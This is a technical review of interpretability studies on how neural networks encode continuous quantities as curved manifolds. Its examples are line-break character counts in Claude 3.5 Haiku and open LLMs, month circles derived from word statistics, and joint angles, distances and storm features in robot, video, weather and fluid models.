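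The researchers then used the mechanism to make Haiku miscount. They noticed that heads which normally attend from one newline to the previous one sometimes attend to the string @@ instead. In git diffs, which list changes to code, @@ marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count. If these heads set where the count starts, inserting @@ into ordinary prose should disrupt it.

In the aluminum example, Haiku originally gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Inserting @@ disrupted this prediction, even though it did not make the line longer. As a control, the researchers inserted 180 two-character strings at the same positions. Most of them reduced the probability moderately and left the newline as the top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, including >>, }} and ||. The more the counting heads attended to an inserted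 string, the more it tended to change the newline's probability.

Gurnee and colleagues call these cases visual illusions, by analogy with the arrowheads that make one line look longer than another, though they say the analogy with human vision is loose. The effect also appeared when they asked Haiku directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, regardless of the order of the options. The experiment is valuable because the researchers used their knowledge of the mechanism to choose a string that nobody would otherwise have expected to matter.

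### The curve in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outsiders cannot repeat these measurements on it. The first attempts to find the curve in open models were informal reports posted online. *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (Sinii, January 2026), the earliest, is an unfinished draft. It plots principal components for Llama-3.1-8B but has placeholder text instead of findings.

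The fuller report followed in February. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and looked for the count in seven models. Because the January draft has the same first author, the two do not amount to independent reproductions. These are the February results, with the layer at which a linear probe read the count best:

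| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The models with high scores had smooth curves that passed through the counts in order. A random walk would put about 83% of its variance in the first three components, so in every model except GPT-2 the variance is more concentrated than smoothness alone would explain. Open sparse autoencoders for Llama and Gemma-2 also contained features with hill-shaped tuning curves. One in Llama peaked near 62 characters and one in Gemma-2 near 69, and the peaks of the top 20 features in each model covered nearly the whole line. Automatically generated descriptions of these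 features often left out their connection with position.

The results also differed from Haiku's. The character count was never most readable in the first two layers, and three components were usually enough, whereas Haiku needed six. Linear probes were also less accurate, though the data differed as well as the models.

How well a probe reads the character count is a poor guide to how well a model breaks lines. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m, but it predicted only 36.1% of the newlines correctly, against 63.8% for the larger model. Size does not explain the differences either, since GPT-2 XL is several times larger than Pythia-410m and predicted only 19.7%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matter more, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

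The design has a serious limitation because every line was 150 characters wide, so a token 100 characters into a line always had about 50 left. A model that represented only the characters remaining, or the fraction of the line already used, would have produced the same curves and probe scores. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the line width.

The fixed width also weakens a finding in the web version of the two researchers' T-Tech report. They measured the angle of each centroid in the plane of the first two components and found that, in the stronger models, the curve would complete a full turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width. But any curve that nearly closes over the measured range has a period close to the length of that range, which here was always 150 characters. Wrapping the same documents at 80 characters would show whether the period changes with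 the width. The report includes no interventions, so it does not show that these models use the curves to break lines.

A more formal study, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), has since provided some evidence on that question. It again used Llama-3.1-8B, with widths of up to 300 characters, and treated the model's character count as a helix. The researchers trained a small set of additional weights to bring the model's centroids closer to an ideal helix, without training it on the newlines. The average distance between the predicted and the correct line break fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the newlines reduced it to 4.6. This suggests that the helix and the line breaks are related. However, putting the sharpened representation back into the original model did not reproduce the gain, so the training must have changed something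 else that matters.

Researchers can follow the curve as it forms in a smaller model. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small transformer trained on synthetic text with one fixed line width. The curve for the count emerged fairly suddenly, when the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the count subspace early in training had no effect, but the subspace's influence on the task grew as the curve formed.

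It is less clear whether other counts work the same way. Gurnee and colleagues found similar curves in Haiku for the row and column numbers of tables. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar studied bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found one-dimensional curves tiled by features when the value could be computed from the token itself, but higher-dimensional or incoherent representations when the task required combining information across positions. Character counting does not fit neatly into that division, because it requires adding up lengths across a whole line and still gives a clean curve in Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how well the model does the task, which is common in its training data.

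## Why one number takes up several dimensions

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count in six dimensions, although one dimension would be enough to keep the counts in order along a straight line. Researchers have offered two explanations for the extra dimensions, one based on what a network can store and read back reliably in limited space, and the other on patterns in its training text.

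### Too few directions and too many

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the two simplest ways to store a count from 1 to 150 both work badly. The first stores the count as the length of a vector in a single direction. If neighbouring counts have to be 1 unit apart to stay distinct despite noise, the vector for 150 is 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers handle such a range poorly, partly because they rescale activations to a standard length before using them, which makes vectors that differ only in length identical. Adding a constant in a second direction helps only a little. If the count $t$ sits at ($t$, 1), the angle between counts 1 and 2 is 18°, but the angle between 149 and 150 is 0.003°. Any straight line covers less than 180° as seen from the origin, so 150 counts on a line can be at most about 1.2° apart on average.

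The second way gives every count its own perpendicular direction. This uses 150 dimensions and handles errors in the count poorly. If the attention heads compute 43 instead of 42, the activation is as far from the correct one as if they had computed 143.

A curve avoids both problems, since neighbouring counts get similar vectors and all vectors can have the same length. Bending the curve through more dimensions also makes it longer, which leaves more room between neighbours. On a circle of radius 1, 150 evenly spaced points are 0.042 apart. Suppose instead that the curve goes around one circle once while going around a second, perpendicular circle five times:

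$$\frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 5t,\ \sin 5t)$$

Every vector still has length 1, but neighbours are now 0.15 apart, 3.6 times as far as before. However, two points a fifth of a turn apart on the first circle have the same position on the second. Their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.65, so noise could cause a later layer to treat one as the other. Adding circles with speeds of 2, 3 and 4 would make such errors less likely, but each circle would take up two more dimensions.

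If the extra dimensions are there to provide resolution, variables with fewer values should need fewer dimensions. This seems to be true in Haiku. For the number of characters remaining, which the researchers studied only below 40, two components capture 92% of the variance. The curve for the length of the next word, from 1 to 15 characters, is only slightly bent. But the comparison is only suggestive, because these representations come from different layers and serve different purposes.

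Extra dimensions also allow more computation. With one-dimensional codes, the dot product of a count of 42 and a width of 50 is 42 × 50. It grows with either number and has no peak where the two match, so the boundary heads could not use it to detect the end of a line. Modell and colleagues make a more general argument about linear maps, which perform much of the computation between layers. For a linear map to produce any polynomial of degree $p$ in the variable, the curve needs $p$ + 2 dimensions, one of which keeps the vectors at equal length. Their working hypothesis is that networks arrange their representations to make such maps as expressive as possible. These arguments give good reasons why a curve would help a network, but they don't show that training produced the curve for those reasons.

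### Ringing

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the compromise with a simple physical model. They simulate 100 points on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions, ordered in a ring. Each point attracts the six nearest points on either side in that order and repels all the others. The points settle into a closed curve with ripples. Their dot products are high for near neighbours, fall below zero further away, and then rise again, a pattern called ringing. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions makes the curve bend more. In three dimensions, it looks like the seam of a baseball, much like the loops that Modell and colleagues found for colours and dates.

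The model shows that ringing arises when many points in a small space have to be close to their neighbours and far from everything else. It contains no network or text, and it doesn't explain why Haiku has that level of precision, because the researchers chose the width of the zone to match the error of their probes.

A smaller example shows where the ringing comes from. Take eight points on a circle and suppose that the ideal similarity is 1 between a point and itself, 0.5 between neighbours, and 0 otherwise. The eigenvalues of this table of similarities are

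$$\lambda_k = 1 + \cos(2\pi k/8), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, 7$$

which gives 2 once, 1.71 twice, 1 twice, 0.29 twice and 0 once. An exact version therefore needs seven dimensions. If there is room for only five, the best approximation keeps the five largest eigenvalues, and the similarity of two points $m$ steps apart becomes

$$s(m) = \tfrac18\big[\,2 + 3.41\cos(\pi m/4) + 2\cos(\pi m/2)\,\big]$$

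| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal similarity | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best in five dimensions | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| Best in three dimensions | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.18 |

In five dimensions, the similarity falls below zero at three steps and rises to 0.07 at four. The two missing dimensions would have cancelled that 0.07. Removing dimensions also reduces resolution. The distance between neighbouring points falls from 1 in the exact version to 0.87 in five dimensions and 0.50 in three.

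The cosines appear because the ideal similarity between two points depends only on the number of steps between them, and waves are the eigenvectors of any table of similarities with this property, as in the earlier calculation for PCA. The eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients of the similarity, which are the amounts of each wave needed to build it. A narrow peak needs many waves, including fast ones. Removing the fast waves widens the peak and leaves ripples on either side, like the faint echoes next to sharp edges in a heavily compressed image.

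Gurnee and colleagues call rippled representations optimal. In the calculation, this means that the five dimensions give the smallest squared error for a target similarity that the researchers assumed. The calculation does not show whether Haiku's training favours that target.

The waves explain how a linear map can slide the curve along itself, as the boundary heads require. The repelling points don't explain this, because generally no linear map can do it for the curves that the physical simulation produces.

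In Haiku, the directions of the probes and of the crosscoder features also ring. These are vectors in the full activation space, so their ringing doesn't come from PCA, which produces waves from smooth data. A long random walk in many dimensions doesn't ring in the full space, because the dot product of two points only falls as they get further apart and so never turns positive again after going negative. Ringing in the full space is therefore better evidence of a compressed curve than an arch in a PCA plot. Over the first few layers, the similarities also become more sharply peaked and the ringing gets stronger, as we would expect if the number of dimensions stays limited.

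### Curves from word statistics

The other explanation starts from the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, study word embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector and training uses only how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which $i$ and $j$ occur together. They measure how far this exceeds chance:

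$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

$M$ is 0.67 if "January" and "February" occur together twice as often as chance would predict, and 0 if they do so only as often as chance predicts. Earlier work had shown that word2vec, a standard method for training embeddings, learns vectors whose dot products match $M$ about as closely as the available dimensions allow. In effect, training keeps the largest components of $M$, much as PCA would.

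The researchers then assume that $M$ depends only on the time between two months. January and February, for example, should have the same value as November and December. This makes the table for the months the same kind of table as the one for the eight points, so its components are again waves. The vector for month $m$ consists of pairs

$$a_n\cos(2\pi n m/12), \quad a_n\sin(2\pi n m/12), \qquad n = 1, 2, \dots$$

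The first pair is a circle, and the second, which goes around twice a year, bends that circle into a saddle. In Wikipedia, $M$ falls off roughly exponentially with the gap between months. For an exponential fall-off and closely spaced dates, the sizes of the waves are, up to a common factor,

$$a_n \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi^2 n^2 \sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the time over which the similarity falls by a factor of $e$, measured in half-years. If that time is three months, the second wave is 56% as large as the first and the third is 39% as large. The text therefore determines both the circle and the size of its ripples.

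Karkada and colleagues tested this on embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and on activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B. They estimated $\sigma$ from the text, not from the embeddings. The predicted shapes matched both well, but the predicted overall scale was usually wrong. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the test for the months of the year on a smaller Wikipedia corpus of 17 million tokens. The average value for each gap predicted the values for individual pairs of months with an R² of 0.87. The embeddings matched the predicted positions with a mean cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months. This supports the assumption about gaps, but the evidence is not very independent because the second test also used Wikipedia and the same theory of embeddings.

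The theory also predicts that plotting any two components of the embeddings against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by two waves at right angles. Karkada and colleagues found such curves for calendar dates and for the years from 1700 to 2020. The curves alone are weak evidence for the theory, because random walks produce them too.

The assumption that only the gap between two years matters fails at the two world wars, where the curve for the years has kinks because Wikipedia has an unusual number of articles about them. Another exception is "May", which sits away from its place on the circle of months because it is also a verb. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, its displacement in Gemma fades over the layers. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that an account based on fixed word vectors can't explain this correction.

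The theory also explains why a linear probe can read a number from a rippled curve. The probe can add up waves to approximate a straight line. For a variable that wraps around, one pair of waves explains 61% of the variance, as it did for the plain circle earlier. Two pairs explain 76%, and three explain 83%. The remaining error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of waves. When the researchers fitted probes to embeddings of the years from 1900 to 2020, the error on the training years fell at about this rate.

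### Removing the months from each other's company

If pairs of months produce the circle, removing those pairs should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance and rebuilt the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out when choosing the components to plot.)

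The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and for "beach" it is the other way around. Suppose that word $i$ has a favourite time of year $t_i$ and that its frequency at time $t$ is

$$P(i \mid t) = P_i\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

where $g$ peaks at zero. If words depend on each other only through the time of year, averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence that depends only on $t_i - t_j$, so the components are waves once again. The more seasonal words there are, the larger those components become. Removing the months' pairs changes only 144 entries in a very large table, so it hardly affects them.

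In a small test, ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This is the best evidence for the account, because it identifies which words in the text the order depends on. The test shows that the limited number of dimensions matters here too. With enough dimensions to match every entry of the idealised table, the embeddings would also reproduce the missing pairs, and the circle would disappear.

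### Whether the explanations compete

The two calculations are nearly the same. Both start from a table of similarities that depends only on the gap between values, and both keep the table's slowest waves. Gurnee and colleagues derive the table from the need to distinguish nearby values, while Karkada and colleagues derive it from the text. For months, it seems reasonable to combine the two explanations. The text would explain the curve's shape (which months are neighbours and whether the curve closes), and the limit on dimensions would explain its resolution.

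*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for combining two explanations, the correlations between features and the pressure to compress them. Small autoencoders were trained to compress and reconstruct a list of twelve features, correlated as if on a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, each had its own direction. The correlations were the same throughout, so they alone could not have produced the circle. On Wikipedia text, the months likewise formed a circle in narrower autoencoders and became nearly perpendicular in wider ones.

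But correlations are not always necessary. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to say which of two US cities lies further north or west, showing it each pair only once so that no cities were correlated. The network still learned a map, from which a linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an average R² of 0.98. Networks trained on modular addition form circles under similar conditions. In these cases, the task requires the coordinates or the angle.

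The character count is probably more like the cities than the months. No word means "42 characters into the line", so there are no neighbouring words to count, and Haiku has to add up token lengths to get the number. The derivation from word statistics therefore doesn't cover the character count. A broader version might, since the count predicts newlines, but no one has worked that out.

To test whether word statistics or the demands of the task shape the curve, an experiment could change the text and the task independently. For the character count, researchers could train two small models on the same prose, one with a strict line limit and the other with lines that end up to ten characters early at random. If the need for resolution shapes the curve, the first model should have a sharper curve with more ripples. For months, they could change which months occur together, and with which seasonal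 words, while keeping questions such as "What is two months after March?" the same. A circle in the rearranged order would suggest that word statistics shape the curve, while a circle in calendar order would suggest that the task does. A model might also learn both orders, perhaps in different layers.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, have already run an experiment of this kind on the numbers 0 to 999. They trained language models with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and varied the training text. In one version, they replaced every number with another drawn at random in proportion to its frequency, which destroyed any connection between a number and its context. The embeddings still had strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. But a linear probe could no longer identify, for example, which numbers share a last digit, though it did this well on the model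 trained on the original text. Waves can therefore come from word frequencies alone, so a separating experiment has to check whether the values are distinguishable.

The design of the network matters too. An LSTM, an older kind of language model, had stronger waves of period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but a probe on the LSTM's embeddings did no better than chance. This is evidence against Karkada and colleagues' suggestion that such geometry is largely independent of architecture, although periodic patterns in digits are not quite the same as a smooth curve.

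Neither explanation accounts for changes in resolution along a curve. Haiku's tuning curves get wider at higher counts, and recent years are further apart than early ones in GPT-2, but the calculations treat a gap of one the same everywhere. Unequal amounts of text about different years might explain the spacing in GPT-2, much as the wars explain the kinks. For character counts, larger errors in longer sums are a plausible cause, but nobody has derived the widening from them. Both explanations also leave open why the count takes six dimensions in Haiku when three are usually enough in the open models.

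## Physical quantities in robot, weather and fluid models

A language model encounters the months of the year as words, so it is hard to separate the shape of the variable from how people write about it. A robot's joint angle has a value independent of text, and a researcher can set it exactly in a simulator without changing the rest of the scene. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* did this with MolmoBot, an open model that controls a robot arm.

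MolmoBot receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the mug", and outputs movements. It has two parts with 36 layers each. The vision-language part reads the instruction and the images from two cameras, one with a fixed view of the workspace and one on the robot's wrist. The action expert reads the robot's joint angles and, in ten steps, refines random noise into a short sequence of movements. Each layer of the action expert can also read the layer at the same depth in the vision-language part, but no information flows the other way. The vision-language part therefore has to infer the arm's pose from images, while the action expert receives it as numbers.

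Position is a useful baseline. The researchers moved the gripper to many places above a work surface in simulated houses and fitted a linear probe to its three coordinates. Three dimensions of the vision-language part's activations were enough to predict the position in unseen houses with an R² of 0.92, and straight paths through the room stayed almost straight in this subspace. This straightness is partly built in, because the subspace consists of the directions the probe uses. If the probe is accurate, equal steps through the room must produce nearly equal steps in the subspace. The activations could still curve in other directions.

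### A wrist angle that does not wrap around

For the wrist, the researchers varied one joint and used PCA, which isn't biased towards straight lines in this way. They started from one arm pose and set the joint to 38 evenly spaced angles across its full range, from −172.8° to +172.8°. They kept the other joints still, rendered new camera images at each angle, and recorded the action expert's activations at layer 9. The activations trace an open arc on the first two principal components. The gripper is in almost the same physical pose at both ends of the range, which are only 14° apart the short way round, but the two activations are far apart.

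Any smooth sweep tends to produce an arch in a PCA plot, so a second test, which measured distances in the full activation space, is more informative. The researchers drove the simulated joint past its limit and through several complete turns. After each turn, the images were identical to those at the start, and only the joint reading had changed. The vision-language part received the same inputs as at the start, so it necessarily returned to exactly the same activation. The action expert's activation was 28.8 units from its starting point after one turn, and it did not return on later turns.

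The robot study gives two reasons for the open arc. First, the joint limit prevents the joint from moving 20° forwards to get from 170° to −170°, as a freely turning joint would. It has to go 340° back, so a good controller must not treat the two angles as neighbours. Second, the action expert receives the angle as a plain number, and 170 and −170 are at opposite ends of the range. If it received the cosine and sine instead, the two angles would be only 0.35 apart on a circle of radius 1.

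The evidence favours the second reason. Both parts of MolmoBot control the same limited joint, but the vision-language part, which receives only images, has a trace of the wrist angle whose ends lie close together. This trace is weak, with an R² of 0.31 compared with 0.87 in the action expert. The full-turn test doesn't isolate the effect of the joint limit, because it used readings far outside the training range, and nothing in training would make a network give the same activation for 10 and 370. Even an untrained network would probably fail to return to its starting activation after a full turn. Retraining the policy with the same joint limits but with sines and cosines as inputs would separate the two explanations.

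A second sweep tilted the gripper and rotated the tilt around a vertical axis, so a full turn would return the gripper to its starting orientation. This trace was open too, but the arm's limits stopped the sweep after 228°. Even a perfect circle would look open if swept only partway, so the result adds little.

### Edits that the robot corrects

The researchers then changed the wrist angle in the activations to see what the robot would do. Adding one fixed vector does not follow a curve, so they trained a small autoencoder to map the activations onto an exact circle. To add 20°, they rotated the point on the circle by 20°, decoded it, subtracted the decoded original point, and added the difference to the activation.

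A single edit of 20° or 40° in either direction, made mid-task, turned the robot's wrist about 0.33° (± 0.08°) in the opposite direction for each degree written. When the researchers repeated the edit at every query for 32 steps, the wrist turned 1.0 to 1.3 times the written angle, again in the opposite direction.

The robot study explains this by distinguishing activations that represent the model's estimate of its current state (belief) from those that represent the movement it is about to command (action). Suppose the wrist is at 10° and should stay there. If someone edits the belief activation to represent 30°, later layers will command a turn of −20° to correct an error that does not exist. Editing an action activation would instead move the wrist as the edit specified.

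This explanation predicts that the corrections should shrink as the apparent gap closes. If the model closes a third of the gap at each query, a 20° edit produces a first correction of 6.7° and a second of 4.4°, and the total approaches 20° without exceeding it. With one query every eight steps, the total after 32 steps should be 16°, or 0.8 times the edit. The measured ratio is higher, at 1.0 to 1.3, and four equal corrections would give 1.33. So the corrections may not shrink, in which case the edit would act more like a steady command in the wrong direction than like a false belief. Other explanations are possible, since controllers often overshoot and a degree on the autoencoder's circle may not be exactly a degree for the policy. Holding the edit for longer would help distinguish a false belief from a steady command, because the wrist should eventually stop only if the edit acts like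 a false belief.

The gripper command, by contrast, is close to binary. At layer 32 of the action expert, activations form two clouds, one for open and one for closed. The researchers used gradients from the model's output to search for vectors that flip the gripper command without moving the arm. Those vectors pointed from each cloud towards the other, and a single direction accounted for about 70% of their variance. Steering along that direction alone also flipped the command, but it disturbed the arm joints more than the full vectors did. Avoiding this took several more directions.

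The wrist and gripper edits differ in method and layer as well as in variable, and any of the three could explain the difference in results, so we can't conclude that the wrist is a belief and the gripper an action. The researchers found the gripper edits by searching for whatever changed the output, so those edits were almost certain to land on an action. They built the wrist edits at layer 9 without reference to the output. A search from the output might have found a vector that turns the wrist as intended, and an edit built from the gripper's measured position might have provoked compensation.

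Contact between the gripper and the object is binary, so there are only two clusters to find, and a curve between them would not represent anything. A linear classifier on the vision-language part detected contact with 91.3% accuracy, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common answer. During a normal grasp, contact always comes at about the same stage, so the classifier could have been detecting the stage instead. To check this, the researchers moved the object into the gripper early or pulled it away during a grasp, and the classifier still did well above chance.

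### One distance on two scales

The robot needs to know its distance to the target more precisely when grasping than when approaching. An error of 3 cm hardly matters during the approach but ruins the grasp. The researchers placed the target object at many distances up to 70 cm from the gripper and fitted one linear probe to distances below 15 cm and another to those above. The near probe was off by about 1.3 cm and the far probe by about 3.6 cm.

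They then tested whether the two probes depend on the same directions. They removed the far probe's direction from the activations, fitted a new far probe to what was left, removed that too, and repeated this 32 times. The R² for far distances fell from 0.84 to almost zero, while the R² for near distances stayed at 0.71. Removing near directions had the opposite effect.

In a second version, each probe covered the whole range but had a clipped target. For an object at 5 cm, the "metre" probe should read 15 and the "centimetre" probe 5. At 40 cm, they should read 40 and 15. The two readings traced an L when plotted against each other. The probe directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.04. Two copies of the same probe fitted to different houses had a similarity of only about 0.23, so noise explains only part of the difference between the two probes.

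To test whether the clipped targets alone could produce this result, the researchers repeated the analysis on synthetic activations that stored distance along a single direction. The two probes were nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.95, so clipping alone does not explain the result. The researchers also ruled out two simpler explanations, since the gripper's position did not predict near distances and the centimetre probe was just as accurate when nothing was touching the object.

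The robot study describes the result as two rulers, one coarse and one fine, but an L is also a single curve with a bend, much like the sum of two attention heads in Haiku that each cover part of the line. The synthetic control rules out a straight line but doesn't show whether the curve has one sharp corner or bends gradually. If it bends gradually through many dimensions, the near and far directions will be almost perpendicular wherever the boundary between near and far is set. The cosine between these directions stayed below the level for two copies of the same probe at every boundary up to about 30 cm, which fits a gradual bend at least as well as a corner at 15 cm. Testing a third range would help to distinguish a corner from a gradual bend. If there are only two rulers, probes for 20–40 cm and 40–70 cm should agree.

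Low cosines between probes are also weak evidence by themselves. For the direction from the gripper to the object, the near and far probes had a cosine of 0.081, compared with 0.130 for copies of the same probe, but a single probe was about as accurate across both ranges as the pair. For distance, the better evidence is that the pair was more accurate than a single probe across the whole range.

The researchers suggest that the code splits because, with limited numerical precision, one direction could not represent both scales. They did not vary the precision, and the two cameras could also have caused the split. The wrist camera sees the object up close just before a grasp, while the fixed camera may be more useful at a distance. Blocking one camera at a time would show whether each ruler depends on a different camera.

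### On real robots

The researchers looked for the same structures in MolmoBot and two other policies, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, using recordings of real robots. The recordings have no ground truth for the object's position, so the researchers used the distance to the place where the gripper eventually closed. All three models had separate coarse and fine rulers for this distance. The pattern was sharper in π0.5 and MolmoAct2 than in MolmoBot, which had been trained only in simulation.

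Steering the gripper also transferred well to both new models. A single direction flipped the gripper command in at least 94% of attempts in each model, although it accounted for only 59% of the variance of the steering vectors in π0.5 and 31% in MolmoAct2. The researchers measured these flips in the models' outputs and did not test them on a robot.

The wrist result is the weakest. Linear probes predicted its angle with an R² between 0.52 and 0.69, and results differed most across the three models for this variable. An operator also recorded one sweep of a real wrist, and the activations traced a noisy arc in both models. In π0.5's action expert, the arc appeared only when the researchers fixed the random noise and looked at an intermediate step of refinement. The sweep confirms that the representation curves, but it covered less than half a turn, from −79° to +84°, so it cannot show whether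 the curve closes into a circle.

The models' overall agreement was well above that of a shuffled baseline. The researchers note that part of this agreement comes from fitting every model's coordinates to the same labels.

### Direction and speed in video models

An object's direction of motion has no limits like those of a robot joint, so a network could represent it as a circle. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two families of networks that learn from video by predicting hidden parts of it. They used clips of a ball moving in a straight line. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. At that depth, many units had smooth, cosine-shaped tuning curves, with preferred directions covering all 360°, and together they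 formed a ring. Speed did not form a ring, as expected, since the highest speed is not next to the lowest. This does not show whether speed lies on a straight line or an open curve.

The ring is good evidence of a continuous code, but its size is puzzling. A unit with preferred direction $p$ and cosine tuning responds to direction $\theta$ with

$$\cos(\theta - p) = \cos p\,\cos\theta + \sin p\,\sin\theta$$

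Every such unit is a combination of the same two functions, so any number of them together trace an ellipse in a plane. Yet Joseph and colleagues fit 40 to 50 direction probes in a row, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones, before accuracy fell to chance. Steering the direction along a single probe left an average error of more than 80°, compared with 90° for random guessing. Steering along all the probes at once reduced the error to less than 0.5°.

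Part of the answer may be that this procedure overcounts. In the earlier example, the activation is $z\,(1, 0) + s\,(1, 1)$, so the network writes $z$ along one direction, and the best probe is (1, −1). Removing the probe's direction leaves only the component along (1, 1), which still predicts $z$ with an R² of 0.2. A second probe would therefore succeed even though there is only one direction to find. The 32 rounds of removal in the robot study have the same problem, so they aren't a reliable count of dimensions. The steering result is also partly circular, because Joseph and colleagues changed the activation along their probes and then used probes to measure the effect. It doesn't show how the rest of the network would respond.

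A more basic worry is that the probes may not detect motion at all. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, point out that a probe could infer leftward motion from features that record only the ball's position at each moment. In the clips that *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) used, for example, the object's position in the first time step was enough to tell whether it would move left or right. A probe on SigLIP, a model for still images, scored 97.4 on this task, compared with 98.8 for V-JEPA.

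Li and colleagues designed clips that rule out this shortcut. The ball can start anywhere, including off the screen, so that at every moment it is equally likely to be at any visible point. A feature that responds only to position then has the same expected activity throughout the clip, and its average covariance with speed or direction is zero, so features with a nonzero covariance must use more than one frame. The team found such features in all three video models they tested and in none of the image model layers they tested. But the test can't identify which aspect of motion a feature represents, and removing these features did not consistently harm the models more than removing other features.

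Joseph and colleagues' data also suggest that their networks compute direction from several frames. When they suppressed attention between nearby points in space and time at the depth where the ring appears, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy on still images hardly changed. If the probe had only read starting positions, the suppression should have affected it less.

### Seasons and storms in GraphCast

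Weather depends on two circular variables, the time of day and the time of year. GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model, represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points and stores 512 numbers for each. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained an SAE on a middle layer using forty years of weather data. Averaged over the globe, the activity of the SAE's features had clear cycles of half a day, a day, half a year and a year. The half cycles arise because a feature that responds to daytime conditions can become active on one side of the planet and then, twelve hours later, on the other.

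Two of the yearly features rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from other variables, but acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. Sea ice has such a regular yearly cycle that any yearly feature with the right timing would follow it. Comparing the same date in different years would be a better test, because a feature that represents sea ice should be weaker in years with unusually little ice.

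As a control, they also trained SAEs on a GraphCast with random weights, and its features had the same daily and seasonal peaks. This happens because the weather itself goes through a yearly loop, and a network whose activations change smoothly with its input will turn that loop into another loop even if it has learned nothing. A ring of dates in GraphCast would therefore be weak evidence of a learned representation. However, the trained model's features matched weather phenomena much more closely than the random model's, which mostly marked fixed regions of the globe. The same control would be useful in other studies, including the one of MolmoBot's wrist, since an untrained action expert that receives the raw angle would probably trace an open curve too.

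One GraphCast feature, which is active around tropical cyclones, fits the one-direction picture well. MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied its strength by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 while the model forecast Hurricane Ida. Stronger activity produced higher winds and lower pressure, and weaker activity did the reverse. Moderate changes kept wind and pressure in the balance that physics requires, but the largest increase produced an impossible runaway storm. Changing the length along one direction was enough to control storm intensity, a continuous variable, so we can't assume that every continuous quantity in a physical model needs a curve.

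### Enstrophy in Walrus

Walrus is a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters that predicts how fluids and similar systems evolve. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, trained an SAE with 22,528 features on one of its middle layers. They tested it on a simple shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices. To find features worth examining, they compared each one with the enstrophy, which measures the total amount of swirling motion:

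$$\mathcal{E} = \int |\omega|^2\,dx$$

Here $\omega$ is the vorticity, the local rate at which the fluid rotates. They summed a feature's activity over the whole flow at each time step of one simulation, then calculated the rank correlation between these sums and the enstrophy.

The highest correlation between a feature and enstrophy was 0.85. To decide which correlations were significant, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times, which gave a threshold of 0.30. About 10% of the features passed it (a caption in the paper gives 6%), when about 1% should pass by chance. They conclude that enstrophy does not distinguish features very well. A less cautious interpretation is that this one variable could organise more than a thousand features.

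Their caution is justified, because in this flow enstrophy is almost a clock. The flow is two-dimensional and periodic, and nothing stirs it from outside. The equations of motion then imply

$$\frac{d\mathcal{E}}{dt} = -2\nu\int |\nabla\omega|^2\,dx \le 0$$

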